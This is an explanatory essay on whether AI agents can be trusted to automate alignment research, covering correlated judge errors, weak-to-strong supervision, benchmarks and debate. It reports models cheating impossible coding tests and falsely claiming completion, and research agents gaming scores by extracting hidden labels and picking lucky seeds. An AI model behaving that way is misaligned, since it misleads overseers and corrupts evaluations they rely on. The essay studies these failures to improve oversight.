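| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 (50%) |
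| After training | 10 | 50 | 46 of 60 (77%) |

The research has improved, and even the number of missed errors has fallen slightly. But reviewers now miss most of the errors that remain, so a clean review is less informative about them than before. Training makes the research worse only if it also adds subtle errors, for instance by rewarding persuasive writing. The study in which models trained on human feedback misled readers and programmers is some evidence that this can happen, though its reward models had no access to the facts.

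Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures are good evidence that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but little evidence that reviewers miss it, since somebody caught every case counted. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are easy to catch today and expect later ones to be harder to catch.

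They also expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Few human researchers would make this mistake, and few reviewers would look for it. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. If agents design their own measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later work that relies on it. These are reasons to expect AI research to differ from human research, but they don't measure whether it does.

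### Sound results that add up wrongly

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. With invented numbers, suppose the probability of scheming was 20% before the papers, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the results are independent, they multiply the odds against scheming by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, taking them from 4 to 1 to about 236,000 to 1.

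Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that after reading them we still think there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers provide no information and the probability of scheming remains 20%. The overall probability is then at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, nearly 5,000 times as high as in the first calculation. The first calculation can be this far off even if every paper reported its results correctly and stated its assumptions.

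Papers can share errors because the same model wrote them, the same people reviewed them, or they use the same methods. Some of these connections are hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. For example, suppose you toss two fair coins and record each result and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but knowing both tells you the third.

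Connections between papers can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed agents couldn't do this would fail at once.

The reasoning about probability here is sound. How much it matters depends on how strongly the evidence is correlated, and an imagined example can't establish that.

### Why similar judges add little

Correlation is easier to measure among judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

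For each of the 36 pairs of judges, Kohli then calculated φ (phi), the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling turns this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

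The formula comes from the variance of an average. If every judge's errors have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, then

variance of the judges' average error = σ² × (φ + (1 − φ) / k)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. The average of the nine judges varies about as much as the average of two judges with unrelated errors. At this correlation, adding more judges can't raise the number of effective votes above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

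| Judges | Effective votes if φ = 0 | If φ = 0.2 | If φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

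Choosing models from different developers made little difference. The most similar pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.603. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike, which reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

Some items are hard for everyone, which would produce correlated errors even if the judges had nothing else in common. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items according to how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with finer groups. A more serious concern is that the "correct" label is only the most popular one, so nine models that share a reasonable minority reading of an ambiguous sentence are counted as making the same mistake. This can't explain all of the correlation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective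 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a different test with fixed right answers about which of two responses was better.

The human annotators seem to have been more independent. Assuming the annotators were interchangeable, Kohli estimated that ten of their labels amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on this and two similar datasets.

More sophisticated voting methods didn't solve the problem. The best stable one closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, another study got better results with a method that models what the judges have in common, but neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

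The figure of two votes applies to these models on short classification tasks. Judges of research claims could be more alike than these models are, or less. The formula is also based only on pairs of judges, so it would miss a dependence like the one among the coins.

### Training on tasks that have answers

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for work that people can't reliably judge. One is to train on related tasks with known answers and rely on generalisation, meaning that the skill carries over to the hard tasks. The other, scalable oversight, is to improve the feedback on the hard tasks themselves.

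As an example of generalisation, suppose a developer wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The developer could train the agent to predict the known results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad measurements. Somebody would also have to judge the agent's experiments to find out whether its skill at prediction had carried over to designing them, and judging such experiments was the original problem.

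Bowkis and colleagues think current models probably write well because they were trained on judgments of writing, which people can make reliably. Some people instead take the good writing as a sign that training on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

Researchers can study the problem by using questions with known answers and hiding the answers from the supervisor. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model labels some examples and a larger model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. The small model stands in for a human supervising a more capable AI. As in the debate experiments, researchers measure success by the share of a gap that is recovered. Here the gap is the difference between the small model's accuracy and the large model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels.

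Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The small and large models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap at best. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. If the small model were right 60% of the time and the large one could reach 80% with correct labels, these scores would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

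The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also have their predictions scored on the test data as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably a little too high.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the small model's labels.
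- On programming problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They changed a single prediction, checked whether the score went up and so worked out the hidden label.

Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on less familiar problems didn't reliably expose the shortcuts either, because in mathematics and programming, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on those problems.

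Some of the agents' discoveries also worked on other tasks. Wen and colleagues tested two methods developed on the chatbot data on mathematics and programming, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. They also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

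These results are good evidence that agents can do research when a program can score it, but only indirect evidence about research that no program can score, because calculating the gap recovered requires the correct labels. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution would let developers train models on questions without known answers. The same methods would work there only if human mistakes are similar enough to the small model's mistakes. They may not be, because a large model can often recognise a small model's mistakes but may have learned common human errors from the same books its supervisors read.

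### When benchmarks decide

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, directly addressed the argument of Bowkis and colleagues. They gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and used benchmarks rather than human judgment to test whether a proposed fix worked. For each problem, the agents tried to improve a small model's results on three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark.

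For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. A developer using checkable tasks should therefore use several that measure the same ability in different ways.

The agents' best methods also beat experienced researchers' best proposals on all seven problems that had human proposals. That comparison is less informative because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts.

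With a benchmark, people don't have to judge each method, but someone still has to decide whether a good score on a deception benchmark means that a model is honest. That is one of the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get wrong. The unseen benchmark reduces this risk, though it could share a flaw with the other benchmarks.

### Hiding an answer in the task

Summaries and stories have no answer key, but a developer can build a game around them that has one. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts a party game in which players try to identify a spy. Five copies of a model each summarise a report, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text hidden. All five then read the summaries and vote on which copy is the spy.

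The program knows who the spy is, so it can give a reward of 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for a summary depends on how many votes its writer receives:

spy's reward = −β × (votes for the spy − average votes for the others)

another player's reward = β/4 × (votes for the spy − average votes for the others) − λ × (that player's votes − average votes for the others)

Here β and λ are weights. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, one other player gets two and the remaining three get none. The others average 0.5 votes, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The player with two votes gets 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the players with none get 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125 each.

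Only the voting has a known answer. A panel of judges still rewards the summaries, although those judges are trained to give verdicts that a program can check. The hidden answer seems to help. Training on a mathematics version of the game raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from 68.2% to 79.5%, but only to 71.6% when Wang and colleagues removed the spy.

The game also improved writing. Ten PhD students ranked stories without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to those of its untrained version in 80% of cases on one benchmark and 85% on another. GPT-4o judged the trained model about even with a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores. Training with the game avoided the roughly $900 cost of GPT-4o's grading.

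For research claims, the game has two weaknesses. It rewards summaries that reflect the whole source, so if the source contains a false claim, the players with the full text can all repeat it without attracting suspicion. It also rewards the spy for hiding that it lacks the full text, and because the same model plays both parts, training may teach it to write confidently about things it hasn't read. The main measures of summary quality were word overlap with a reference summary and GPT-4o's preferences, neither of which directly counts invented facts.

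Wang and colleagues also tested whether skills carried over between tasks. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on summaries to the untrained model in 59.1% of writing comparisons. It preferred the model trained on mathematics to the untrained model in only 40.9% of writing comparisons and between 41.7% and 45.6% of summary comparisons, so training on mathematics had made the model worse at both. The result comes from one small model, but it is a reason to doubt that better mathematical reasoning will automatically improve judgment elsewhere. A stand-in task probably has to draw on the same abilities as the real task.

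### What oversight would have to do

Scalable oversight does not rely on this kind of transfer. In decomposition, AI systems or people split a hard question into parts that a person can judge. Debate is meant to narrow a dispute to a point that the judge can settle.

If researchers claim that a new training method makes a model honest, it is fairly easy to check that their code calculated the test scores correctly, but much harder to judge whether a model that is honest during a test would be honest in use. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing proposals for decomposing such judgments assume a person can judge every part correctly. They think decomposition could still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether this is true of alignment research is an open question.

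Someone also has to combine the judgments about the parts, and correlated errors can make the result more or less reliable. Suppose an argument has ten steps that must all hold, and a judge is right about each step 95% of the time. The judge gets all ten steps right 60% of the time if its errors are independent, and 95% of the time if they always occur together. Correlation hurts when several checks guard against the same flaw. If three checks each miss the flaw 10% of the time, all three miss it 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 10% of the time if they always miss it together. A general discount for correlation won't work, because the effect depends on how the argument uses each part.

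Debate was designed for arguments whose steps follow logically from one another, as they do in mathematics. To give reliable feedback on open research questions, a debate would have to:

- end on a point that the judge can settle, perhaps by running a small experiment;
- give the critic enough room to explain an omission, or an assumption that all the evidence shares;
- make true objections more convincing than false ones, even where people tend to be wrong;
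- produce a probability, since winning an argument doesn't show how much doubt remains.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using networks of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as engineers who write safety cases for other systems already do. They also suggest having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to check. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from those studies alone, and its success would measure how much information they preserved. If the original studies shared a mistake, though, the new ones could repeat it.

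Researchers could test these methods by having non-experts judge questions that only experts can answer, then comparing their judgments with the experts' answers. This would be a fair test of whether a method helps people who lack knowledge, but a weaker test of what happens when the experts are wrong too.

### The case for optimism

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that much alignment research is ordinary science. Researchers run experiments, and people have a good record of evaluating experiments. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder, because people check it mainly by thinking about it. But if AI systems can automate the experimental work, they can help automate the rest.

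Reliable checking may not have to cover everything either. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that treated a model's most common answer to a mathematics problem as the correct label for training. In one large run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates, while the average reward kept rising. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. A developer training on research claims could similarly pay for a few well-chosen experiments, although choosing them is harder when the model and its supervisors share a mistake.

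Leike (2026) argues in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable. A critic replied in the comments, much as Bowkis and colleagues argue, that scientists correct one another because they make different mistakes, and that a field run by copies of one model would lose that protection. The critic added that people could not simply check the difficult judgments separately, because even writing code involves dozens of small decisions about what to measure and what to plot.

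Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to correct the agents when they noticed a pattern of errors. Leike thought most of the small decisions don't matter much. Leike also thought that an automated researcher at human level wouldn't need to generalise far beyond human ability, because developers could collect training data from human alignment researchers. Developers could then leave the problem of going further to the automated researcher. Leike conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weaknesses and that there has been little progress on it.

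The best reason to expect good judgment from training on checkable work is that models learn from human work, which combines correct results with judgments about what is clear and important. Mathematicians publish explanations along with their proofs, and programmers know what well-organised code looks like. The critic accepted that these examples guide a model's judgment fairly well today, but argued that they will guide it less well as models go beyond what people can do. There are then fewer human examples to learn from, and training depends more on people's preferences between outputs they only partly understand. A model that has read far more research than any person might also develop a sense of which projects are promising without being able to explain it. People would then have to trust its judgment or give up much of the speed that automation offers.

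Leike's answer is strongest for agents at about human level. If such agents make the same mistakes as the researchers they learned from, their work is no less reliable than human research, which developers already rely on. The plan fails at this stage only if reviewers miss more errors in the agents' work than in people's, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. Researchers could measure this by giving reviewers human and AI papers on questions whose answers became known only after the models were trained, and counting the errors they miss in each group. This test wouldn't work for agents well beyond human level, because it needs questions whose answers people have already established.
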